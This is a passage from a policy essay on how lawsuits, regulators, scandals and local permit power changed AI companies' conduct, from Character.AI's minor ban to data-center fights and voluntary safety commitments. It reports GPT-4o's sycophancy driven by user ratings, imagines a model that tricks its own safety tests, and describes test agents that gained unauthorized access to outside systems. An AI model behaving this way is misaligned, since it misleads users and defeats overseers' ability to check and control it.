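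On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. It limited these chats to two hours a day at first and ended them completely by November 25. Users under 18 could still make stories and videos with the characters. The company also announced a system for checking users' ages.

By then the company was under pressure from families, regulators and legislators. A federal judge had refused in May to dismiss Garcia's suit, and more families had sued in September. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was questioning seven companies about how their chatbots affect children. California had passed a law on companion chatbots two weeks before the announcement, and two senators had introduced a bill to ban them for minors the day before it. The company credited "reports and feedback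 from regulators, safety experts, and parents", according to *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's policy changes to protect younger and vulnerable users*. It did not mention the lawsuits, but a company being sued has good reason not to link a product change to the plaintiffs' claims.

The ban was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because fewer than 10% of Character.AI's users had told the company they were under 18, as Edwards (2025) reported in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. Still, it went much further than most rivals' measures, and chief executive Karandeep Anand said he would not reverse it if users objected.

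Some did object. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely on companion chatbots, includes accounts from users who accepted the need for safeguards but thought age limits treated sexual content as the only thing teenagers wanted. One wrote that many used the apps for "comfort, creativity, and getting through hard moments".

Some people who favored restrictions also worried about the cutoff. A bioethics professor at Berkeley warned that teenagers who lost an AI companion too quickly might be at risk of self-harm or suicide, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but asked what would happen to children who had become emotionally dependent. She also pointed out that the ban left the features that foster dependence in place for adults.

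### Whether children are really locked out

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has confirmed part of the change. It reports that Character.AI removed the chat function for under-18s and introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026. In October 2025, eSafety had sent legal notices to Character.AI and three smaller companies, requiring them to explain how they protected children.

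It is harder to confirm that children can't get in by lying about their age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people who use Character.AI, describes the platform's age restrictions as weakly enforced and says young people still gain access, though it calls this evidence anecdotal. The study relies partly on TikTok, where teenagers share funny conversations and characters they have made.

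State attorneys general count more than 21 million American accounts, of which 2.1 million belong to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). That is about 10%, close to the share of users who gave their age as under 18. If the 2.1 million are mostly teenagers who gave their real age, the ban stops them but misses an unknown number who lied. Setting a low age limit is easy, and every large chatbot already prohibits children under 13. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) argues that online companies can often identify the children on their services but claim they can't and do nothing.

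### A voluntary promise in a bankruptcy sale

Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle five of the families' cases, including Garcia's. Kentucky sued the company and its two founders the same week, accusing the company of marketing its product as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material. The state wants $2,000 for each willful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky v. Character.AI* (2026).

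Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," left it unable to support the business, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* stresses the development costs and puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. Character.AI was also competing with ChatGPT and Gemini, which belong to much larger companies. The lawsuits further weakened the business, but they probably weren't the only cause of the bankruptcy.

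Character.AI's bankruptcy put its ban on minors in doubt. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general warned the court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its users' data. Rijo (2026) found that the company's draft contract for buyers included none of them, in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

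The states kept objecting and may have won important protections. On December 2 the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new firm backed by the investment company Octave Advisors, had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18 and is committed to "high safety and privacy standards". The announcement does not mention the ban on open-ended chat, so the new owner has made no public promise to keep it. The court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

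Anand, whom the company hired in 2025 partly to repair its reputation on safety, had left for Disney in September, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Anand had promised to stand by the ban.

### Meta's rules on talking to children

Meta's scandal began on August 14, 2025, when Reuters revealed internal rules that allowed the company's chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, which ran to more than 200 pages, according to the Reuters report carried by Dawn, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025).

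Meta deleted the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children from its chatbot rules after Reuters asked about them and before the story appeared. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the passages were erroneous and that such conversations should never have been allowed. The prospect of publication was enough to prompt the deletion, before there was time for a boycott or a lawsuit over the rules. Politicians reacted afterwards. Senator Markey's office had written to Meta about its chatbots in September 2023, but he had never seen the passages, so he could not have asked Meta to delete them.

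Stone said the company had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about. One allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Another allowed false medical claims about a living person if the chatbot added a disclaimer. Meta changed the rules that were hardest to defend but kept others that many critics would also have found offensive.

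Meta declined to show Reuters the new version of the rules. In September, Business Insider obtained newer guidelines for Meta's contractors that barred romantic roleplay with minors, which is good evidence that the written rule had changed. But Stone had acknowledged that the company enforced its rules inconsistently, so the chatbots may not always follow the written policy.

Two weeks after the Reuters story, Meta announced "interim changes". Its chatbots would stop discussing self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and romance with teenagers, and would direct them to professional help. Teenagers would also lose access to characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). In October Meta said parents would be able to block AI characters from early 2026. In January 2026, shortly before a trial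 in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters altogether until a new version was ready.

Outside tests since then have had poor results, though they covered a different danger. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN published a test of ten popular chatbots that used accounts for 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland. The test collected 720 responses to 18 scenarios about school shootings, assassinations and bombings. Eight of the ten chatbots helped, and Meta AI and Perplexity did so almost every time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. The result doesn't show that Meta's chatbots still flirt with children, but it suggests that Meta fixed the fault Reuters exposed without making its chatbot safe for 13-year-olds in general.

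### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

OpenAI has faced the clearest case of conflicting public demands. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted screenshots of the chatbot praising absurd business ideas and congratulating someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within four days.

OpenAI published an explanation in early May. It had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press after an answer. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the signal weakened the training that had kept flattery in check. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that something was slightly off, but trials with ordinary users had gone well, and the company released the update. Users then objected in public to flattery that their own ratings had encouraged.

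On August 7 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people had grown attached to the old model, which they found warmer, and some described losing it as losing a friend. Their complaints led Altman to promise within a day to bring it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI also said it would make GPT-5 friendlier. Few, if any, AI companies have conceded to users faster, and the concession restored the model that critics of AI companionship found most worrying.

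Less than three weeks later, on August 26, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged him and that OpenAI had designed it to make users dependent. Seven more suits over GPT-4o followed in November, several of them about adults. State attorneys general also wrote to the industry that year about what the Illinois Attorney General called chatbots' "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

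The warmth that the protesters missed may well be hard to separate from the flattery that the families blamed. Most people who liked GPT-4o presumably came to no harm, and some lonely people may have been better off with it. But a company can't easily keep the model agreeable for these users and also make it push back when someone is in crisis, because it often can't tell them apart. In September OpenAI tried to do both by automatically moving sensitive conversations to a stricter model, and subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o protested again.

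OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, despite another round of protests. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, though by then only subscribers could choose it, which kept the number down. If ChatGPT had about 250 million daily users, that would be roughly 250,000 people. Low usage is enough to explain the decision, since keeping an old model running costs money, and OpenAI did not attribute the retirement to the lawsuits. The lawsuits gave it another reason to retire the model, but they can't have been decisive on their own, because the company kept offering GPT-4o for more than five months after the Raine family sued.

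### Parental controls and the adult mode

The Raines' suit had a more direct effect on teenagers' accounts. A week after they filed it, OpenAI promised parental controls, which it released on September 29, 2025. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the chatbot was unavailable, switch off some features and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress. A Washington Post columnist got around the controls in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. They could help a family that agreed to use them, but would do little for a teenager determined to hide something.

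OpenAI has since introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features that switches on automatically for users known or suspected to be under 18. The features include broader parental controls and limits on how far the chatbot can present itself as human. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for the children's media group Common Sense Media, Torney and Radesky welcomed the idea of a separate experience for minors but said that evidence it works was still needed.

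Adult users wanted fewer restrictions. In October 2025, two weeks after the parental controls appeared, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive because of concerns about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people. He said the company would relax the limits and, from December, allow erotic content for age-verified adults. Critics objected that the company was doing this while families were suing it. OpenAI did not release the adult mode in December and shelved it the following March amid objections from staff and investors.

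The adult mode was based on the reasonable idea that adults should decide for themselves what to read. Its weak point was age checking, because a mode that is harmless for adults may harm a 15-year-old whom the system mistakes for one. The lawsuits probably made such mistakes look more expensive. However, OpenAI was also cutting other side projects that spring, including its video app, so it may have dropped the adult mode partly to concentrate on its main products.

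### Grok's antisemitic posts

On July 8, 2025, Grok's account on X praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic claims and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, and the account temporarily stopped giving written answers. Four days later the company apologized for the "horrific behavior". It blamed outdated code that had been active for 16 hours and had led the chatbot to echo users' posts, including extremist ones.

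The episode followed complaints in June from Musk and some of his followers that Grok was too restrained and repeated the views of mainstream media. Musk promised to fix this, and xAI then added an instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could back them up. The company publishes Grok's standing instructions, so outsiders could see that it added this one and removed it during the scandal. The removal is therefore a verified change, but a small one.

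Embarrassment over the posts did not change xAI's general direction. Within a week, the company had released flirtatious animated companions in the Grok app, and the Pentagon had announced a contract with it worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 The Washington Post reported that, according to former staff, xAI had cut safeguards to raise Grok's usage. Former staff may have grievances, and they may not have known every reason for a decision. Still, their account fits what xAI released, and that winter people were using Grok to undress strangers in images.

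If the former staff are right, xAI's managers cared more about usage figures than about public criticism. Users who enjoy a chatbot with few limits can influence the company without campaigning, because the time they spend with it shows up in those figures every day. People harmed by the chatbot affect the figures only if they stop using it, and many of those Grok insulted or depicted were never its customers.

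### Which changes lasted, and what the lawsuits did

| Change | Who wanted it | Had anyone sued over the issue? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft withdraws Tay | Press and public | No | Permanent, apart from an accidental return |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | Parents, regulators | Yes | In force for a year, but a new owner could lift it |
| Meta deletes its rule on romance with children | Reporters, then senators | No | Followed by stricter limits |
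| OpenAI withdraws the flattering update | Users | No | The model itself is now retired |
| OpenAI brings back GPT-4o | Users | No | Undone after six months |
| OpenAI adds parental controls | Parents | Yes | Expanded |
| OpenAI plans an adult mode | Some adult users | Yes, over related harms | Shelved before release |
| xAI removes Grok's "politically incorrect" instruction | Press and public | No | Did not stop later scandals |

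Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI did not need lawsuits to drop chatbot behavior they would not have defended in public, such as racist tweets, romance with children and congratulating people for quitting their medication. Lawsuits seem to have mattered more when restraint meant turning away willing customers, as it did with teenagers on Character.AI.

A lawsuit has two advantages over a scandal in such cases. It lasts for years, so a company can't wait for reporters to lose interest, as King suggested boycotted companies might. It also makes removing a safeguard risky, because a company that does so after families have sued will find it hard to tell the next jury that it didn't know of the danger. OpenAI has expanded its parental controls since the Raines sued, but it kept its concession to GPT-4o's fans only until few enough people were using the model.

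But the lawsuits were not the only cause. Regulators were acting at the same time, and their effect is easier to see in Australia. The three smaller companies that received eSafety's notices had not faced a series of famous lawsuits like Character.AI's, but they changed too. eSafety reports that Nomi improved its age checks, Chai restricted free access to chats with AI companions, and Chub AI withdrew from Australia. The country's online safety codes carry penalties of up to A$49.5 million, a large sum for a small startup.

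American litigation has also left the law unsettled. Because Character.AI settled, no jury decided whether its design caused Setzer's death, and the settlement did not require other developers to adopt the company's limits on minors. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found voluntary commitments largely ineffective at addressing social media's harms and recommends legislation. A statute would bind any future buyer of Character.AI and would apply without a family first having to sue over a death.

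## What happens when the public controls something developers need? Data centers and schools

People who live where a company wants to build a data center can sometimes block it in advance, whereas families could sue over chatbots only after someone had been hurt. Local governments control permits that new data centers need, which gives residents leverage that boycotters usually lack. Data centers house the computers that train and run AI models, and Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) calls this computing power the labs' most valuable resource.

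### How a town can refuse

The largest data centers take up hundreds of acres, often on farmland where zoning rules don't allow industrial buildings. The developer then has to ask the local government to rezone the land. Typically a planning commission studies the request and makes a recommendation, and an elected board votes on it. Residents can speak at the meetings, and they can vote board members out.

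If the board agrees, officials still have to approve a site plan, which shows what the developer will build and where. House (2026) reports in *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center* that in October 2026 this approval was the last major permit Google needed for a one-gigawatt campus near Detroit's airport. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A project can still be stopped after it gets its permits. Blitchok (2026) reports in *Data center news* that in late November Wayne County, which includes the airport, halted work at a Google site.

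Some refusals are on technical grounds. Trenton, Ohio, wanted to annex land from two neighboring townships for an Amazon data center, and both townships refused in August (WYSU's *Madison, St. Clair townships reject Trenton's effort to annex land* (2026)). Trustees in one township said the annexation would break a state rule against creating islands of land that are hard to serve.

Data centers also need a lot of electricity. The local utility has to agree to supply it, and a state commission usually has to approve any special contract or rate. Residents can object, but they have less power at this stage because the decision belongs to the commissioners, whom the governor appoints in most states.

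### How many projects opponents have stopped

The most quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a tracker maintained by the AI research firm 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed from January to March. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, across 49 states.

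Data Center Watch's public summary gives one $130 billion total for blocked and delayed projects. Data Center Watch sells the project-level data separately, so the public can't tell how much of that total opponents prevented. A delayed project may open at its full size a few months late, and the developer of a blocked project may build it somewhere else. Headlines such as The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026) overstate the finding.

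Projects also run late for other reasons. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) quotes an estimate from the analytics firm Currence that perhaps half of the data centers due to start operating in 2026 won't open on time. Trouble getting electricity is a major reason. When a project faces both a hostile township and a long wait for a power line, it is hard to tell which caused the delay. Still, separate data from Heatmap Pro show a record number of cancellations in the same quarter, so the trend is probably real.

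In a May 2026 Gallup survey, 71% of Americans somewhat or strongly opposed a data center in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant, according to Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026). These figures measure what people want near their homes, not their opinion of AI. Platformer attributes some of the opposition to Americans' usual resistance to local building, and says critics have often overstated water use. It takes other complaints more seriously, including higher electricity bills and tax breaks that leave less money for public services.

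### The Michigan town that voted no

Saline Township, a farming community of about 2,300 people, refused to allow a data center, but the project went ahead. The developer Related Digital wanted to build it for Oracle, which would run it for OpenAI as part of Stargate, OpenAI's program for building data centers with partners.

The planning commission unanimously opposed the project, according to WEMU's *Saline Township rejects data center rezoning* (2025), and in September 2025 the township board voted 4 to 1 against rezoning 575 acres. Two days later, Related Digital and the landowners sued, accusing the township of exclusionary zoning, which means unfairly limiting what owners can do with their land (Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*). The accusation had some merit because the township had no land zoned for industry, as TechSpot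 reports.

Within weeks, the trustees settled by accepting a consent judgment, an agreement that a court can enforce, which let the project go ahead. In return, the township got $4 million to preserve farmland, $2 million for a community fund and $8 million for fire services, according to Planet Detroit (2025). The developer also agreed to pay for repairs if its operations dried up neighbors' wells. The township's lawyer, Fred Lucas, said the trustees were choosing between the agreement and what might happen to the township without one, and that their vote was not support for the data center (WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025)).

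Construction began weeks later (Goldman, 2026, *A Michigan farm town voted down plans*). On December 18, Michigan's utility regulator approved the contracts for the site's electricity, and Oracle announced the same day that the work would "move forward rapidly" (Pitcock, 2025, *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan*). In January 2026, the board updated its zoning map to match the judgment, which blocked a referendum that residents wanted. The board later voted 5 to 0 to return the land to farm zoning, after hearing that this would not stop the project (The Sun Times News, 2026).

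The township still controlled one thing that Oracle wanted, a 12-year tax break. By July 2026 the project's estimated cost had passed $43 billion (Braddock, 2026, *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break*). The trustees granted the tax break but capped it at the original cost of $4.8 billion (Lee, 2026, *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement*), about 11% of the new estimate.

Saline's refusal failed because the trustees did not think it would survive in court. Lawsuits don't always work for developers, though. In Upper Merion, Pennsylvania, a developer sued for more time to answer officials' concerns, but a judge lifted the injunction that had protected its applications, and the board rejected the data center campus (WHYY's *Upper Merion board denies hyperscale data center campus near King of Prussia*).

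Saline's experience also complicates some campaigners' advice. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, uses Saline as an example in *Prohibit Rezoning Processes That Transform Agricultural Districts into Data Center Developments*. But a Michigan township that adopted such a ban and had no industrial land elsewhere could face the same kind of lawsuit. Setting aside one place for a data center might be safer. At least 19 Michigan municipalities have since passed moratoriums, temporary bans on new projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *After a $16 billion Stargate AI data center was built*. A moratorium gives officials time to write rules of this kind before a developer applies.

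### OpenAI's community compact

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on dozens of local measures about data centers. Two days later, 40 of the 41 measures decided by then had gone against the industry, according to a Ballotpedia count reported in *OpenAI launches campaign to win public support for data centers* (Mullick, 2026). Texas and Georgia elected governors who had called for a pause on construction. On November 5, OpenAI published its National Community Compact, a set of promises to the places where it builds.

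OpenAI said it had been working on the policies since August. An earlier document on its Ohio project supports this, because in it OpenAI had already promised an "Ohio Community Compact" and yearly public reports on water and energy. The vote may therefore have affected the timing of the announcement more than its contents. But by August opponents had been stopping projects for well over a year, so the company could have known about the problem before the election.

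Several of the promises were even older. In January 2026, OpenAI had committed in *Stargate Community* (2026) to "paying our own way on energy," to creating a tailored plan for every site, and to favoring cooling systems that use little water.

| Promise in November | Was it new? | What would show that OpenAI is keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its sites need | No | Utility contracts and rate decisions that charge none of these costs to other customers |
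| Protect other customers if a project is late or canceled | Yes | A deposit or guarantee that the utility can draw on |
| Use less power when demand is highest | Partly. In January it was one possible approach. | Meter readings from the hottest and coldest days |
| Write a water plan and publish water and electricity use for each site | Partly | Published figures that match the water and power utilities' own readings |
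| Stop using secrecy agreements with officials, with exceptions | Yes | Public records, and officials who say what OpenAI asked them to sign |
| Publish construction plans and noise projections before building | Yes | Noise measurements that residents can compare with the projections |

The electricity promise is the most important to households and probably the hardest to check. When a utility builds a power line for one large customer, it may recover part of the cost from everyone's bills. The promise about cancellations matters because, if the data center is never finished, other customers can be left paying for a line nobody needs. Even a company that pays for its own line can raise its neighbors' bills, because its demand may push up the price of power across the region. The January document said that OpenAI's operations would not increase local electricity prices, which is a stronger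 promise than one to pay for its own electricity and upgrades.

The secrecy promise should be easier to check. Some developers ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents may learn about a project only when it is nearly settled. An official whom OpenAI asks to sign one will know at once, much as its former employees could tell whether the company had released them. But OpenAI will still ask for protection of "proprietary or competitively sensitive information", according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). A company could easily apply that description to its electricity needs, which are among the things residents most want to know.

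The compact has a larger gap. Gil (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout* that it covers future data centers that OpenAI owns and operates. Oracle operates the Saline site and OpenAI is its customer, so the new promises appear not to apply there. The January promises covered every Stargate site, including Saline. The compact's value will depend on how many data centers OpenAI builds for itself and how many it leaves to partners. A month after the announcement, all of the new promises are still only announced changes.

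Pressure also came from President Trump, who supports building more data centers. In March he invited technology companies to the White House to commit to developing their own power supply (Fortune (2026)). Anthropic had made a promise similar to OpenAI's on electricity costs in February. Google made a similar promise for a $17 billion data center in Wyoming on the same day as OpenAI's announcement.

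OpenAI also asked lawmakers to require developers to cover their electricity costs and to limit secrecy agreements. Such laws would bind its competitors too, which is Tegmark's remedy for broken voluntary commitments. The company also wants incentives for firms that use less power at peak times, as it had just promised to do.

### Google Search in schools that ban AI

Schools also control something developers want, because they decide which services pupils can use on school accounts. In the fall of 2026 New York City banned student-facing generative AI through eighth grade. On November 3 *The New York Times* reported that schools banning Google's AI services would lose Google Search as well. Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, told the newspaper that "Search and AI are deeply integrated."

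New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of using monopoly power to force AI into public schools. *Google Tries to Walk Back Controversial School AI Policy Following Political Backlash* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Google responded the same day with what it called a clarification. From early 2027, Search, Gemini and Gemini Notebook will be off by default on children's school accounts, and schools will be able to turn on each one separately.

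A school can therefore refuse Gemini and keep Search, a retreat from what Phillips appeared to say. But Search has its own AI features, AI Overviews and AI Mode, and Google did not say schools could turn those off.

Google also said it would change the AI features to take pupils through problems step by step instead of giving quick answers, with a trial starting in some American schools that month. This responds to one finding by Common Sense Media, that AI Mode completed every assignment in 180 homework tests. It doesn't address the same assessment's findings that the AI features missed clear signs of suicidal thinking and sometimes reinforced disordered eating.

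### Leverage or shame?

Saline residents' overwhelming opposition to the data center won them very little without a secure legal power to stop it. The national press covered their defeat, and one of Oracle's two chief executives later said the industry had mishandled its dealings with communities, but the data center is still being built. The township's $14 million is less than 0.1% of the project's expected cost, which was $16 billion as of spring 2026. The township probably got that money because fighting the lawsuit would have delayed the developer. The trustees did have a clear right to refuse the tax break, and there they could set a limit.

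Polls alone seem to have less effect. In May 2026, when more than 70% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, executives at several leading labs told Axios they were surprised that opinion was so negative. Developers have made their most detailed promises on electricity, water and secrecy, the subjects that can lose them a permit vote.

That comparison favors leverage over shame, but it doesn't isolate the effect of leverage. Paying for power lines costs little compared with a project worth billions, so companies may concede on it more readily than on a military contract, whatever kind of pressure they face. Leverage and shame are also hard to separate, because local boards vote against data centers when angry residents fill their meetings.

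Google's case is less clear. It responded before any school district could drop its services, so embarrassment alone may have prompted the response. But New York had already shown that it would refuse AI products, and Google had reason to think other districts might follow. Google also has leverage over schools, since many rely on Search, and the dispute began because Phillips seemed to be using that leverage.

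### Local costs and AI safety

OpenAI's compact doesn't cover what its models can do or how the company tests them, partly because of what local governments are allowed to decide. A planning commission can consider land use, noise, traffic and water. If a township refused a permit because it distrusted a company's safety testing, the developer would easily win a lawsuit. Saline settled its case even though its objections were about land use.

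On election night, Sam Altman raised a larger danger, writing on X that people should not give up control of the future to superintelligence and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress." He did not specify the limit, so nobody can check whether OpenAI is observing it.

Refusing permits could still affect safety indirectly by slowing the growth of computing power. Morgan Stanley analysts wrote before the midterms that public pushback was "emerging as a binding constraint", particularly on data centers. One town's refusal may only move a project to the next town, but statewide limits would be harder to avoid. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban in early 2026, and advocacy groups in Michigan expect a moratorium from their incoming governor.

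Even so, a delay makes AI safer only if developers or governments use the extra time to reduce the risks, and a town can't require them to. OpenAI's promises are meant to make communities more willing to host data centers. If the promises work, residents may get fairer electricity bills and more notice of what is planned, and OpenAI will be able to build faster.

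## Can reputation guard against risks the public cannot see?

People who live near a proposed data center can study the site plan before construction, but they can't inspect the models that will run there. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or had learned to hide its mistakes from its developers, the public would probably learn of it from the company, an employee or the resulting damage. Supporters of reputational pressure think companies will take care anyway, because they fear what would happen if the truth came out. A simple model can help show when that fear should be strong enough to make them careful.

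### When a precaution pays for itself

Suppose a company can prevent a harm by spending C on a precaution. If it cares only about its reputation, it will spend the money when

C < q × a × L

Here q is the chance that the harm becomes public, a is the chance that people trace it to the company, and L is what the company then loses in customers, staff, investment and goodwill. The numbers in this table are invented.

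| | A visible scandal | A hidden hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A chatbot that flirts with children | A model that can trick its own safety tests |
| Chance that it becomes public (q) | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Chance that people trace it to the company (a) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Loss if they do (L) | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Expected loss (q × a × L) | $81 million | $25 million |
| Cost of the precaution (C) | $20 million | $50 million |
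| Does the precaution pay? | Yes | No |

In the example, exposure of the hidden hazard would cost the company $500 million, ten times the $50 million cost of the precaution. But the chance of exposure is only 5%, so the expected loss is $25 million and the company has no financial reason to prevent the hazard. The precaution would pay for itself only if the chance of exposure rose above 10%.

In the formula, managers care only about money, which is unfair to many of them. But the formula also leaves out several problems that make reputation a weaker safeguard than its results imply.

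Reputational punishment comes after the harm. That is tolerable when a company can repair the damage or prevent a repeat, as Google did when it paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. But punishment is no use against an irreversible accident, and the managers who skipped the precaution may have left before it happens.

A company also can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $100 billion had a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, society should be willing to pay up to $10 billion to remove that risk. The company would pay at most $100 million, even if it were certain to be exposed and blamed, because its loss is capped at $100 billion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and better detection doesn't solve it.

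Many precautions against hidden risks take time, which rivals can use. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading developer that pauses alone to do safety research while a rival six months behind keeps going. In the main scenario, the leader can pause for 12 months before the rival overtakes it. Extending the assumed period of rapid AI progress from 18 months to 36 barely changes this. The result depends on the model's assumption about how fast the rival can catch up, but it is reasonable to worry that a careful company may lose its lead without making the world much safer.

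Pausing has also become very expensive. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years, so the company would owe the money even if it stopped releasing new models.

Finally, fear of exposure can lead a company to spend money on secrecy instead of safety. In the invented scandal, suppose the company could pay $5 million for strict confidentiality rules that cut the chance of exposure from 90% to 10%. Its expected loss would fall to $9 million, so secrecy would cost $14 million in all, compared with $20 million for the precaution. Secrecy can become the more expensive choice if the public punishes a cover-up more harshly than the original fault. If a cover-up doubled the loss from exposure, secrecy would cost $23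 million, and the company would do better to fix the chatbot.

### How hidden risks come to light

Hundreds of employees may know about a hazard that the public can't see, and any of them could tell a reporter, as happened with OpenAI's exit terms. Companies can make leaks less likely, as Google did by closing staff forums, while whistleblower laws make leaking somewhat safer.

Auditors can make it more likely that hidden problems are exposed. Buolamwini and Gebru did this with face-analysis software, which anyone could pay to use. But auditors need a company's permission to look for hazards in a model it uses only internally.

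The best evidence for relying on disclosure is that one company's incident report can prompt another to look for similar incidents. After OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that agents in its internal tests had broken into outside systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

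The formula also leaves out people who act on their conscience whether or not the public would ever find out. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first thought its Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release because they were so good at finding software vulnerabilities. The company let only selected partners use them, although it could presumably have earned more by selling them widely. The restraint may also have helped its business by advertising how powerful the models were and reassuring cautious customers.

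Governments can also act on a risk that most users never notice. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of the same technology with added safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

### The 2023 promises to the White House

Voluntary safety commitments are a good test of whether reputation influences companies, because a company that breaks one risks little except embarrassment. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from leading AI companies, including promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report on what they could do. Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024.

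Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and checked them against what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards the company puts around it. The average score for this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The formula predicts this, since customers can't see how well a company guards its weights until someone steals them.

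However, a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good security reasons not to describe their defenses, and some signers barely develop models of their own. Only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting. The scores therefore measure how openly companies documented their compliance, and a company could score badly even if it kept every promise.

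The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They are among the companies the public watches most closely, so reputation may have made a difference, but they are also large developers with plenty of staff to write reports. Nobody can tell from the 2023 promises whether the companies did anything they would not have done anyway. Partly to make this clear, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish an account of their actions six months after making such commitments.

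### How companies revise their safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve developers published frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version that could still be found and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. It counted changes to things such as who had to act, when, or how firm the duty was. About 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment.

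Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn about each change. Companies failed to announce 64% of the changes on a strict standard, and 30% on a lenient one that accepts a vague mention of the subject. On the strict standard, they failed to announce 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

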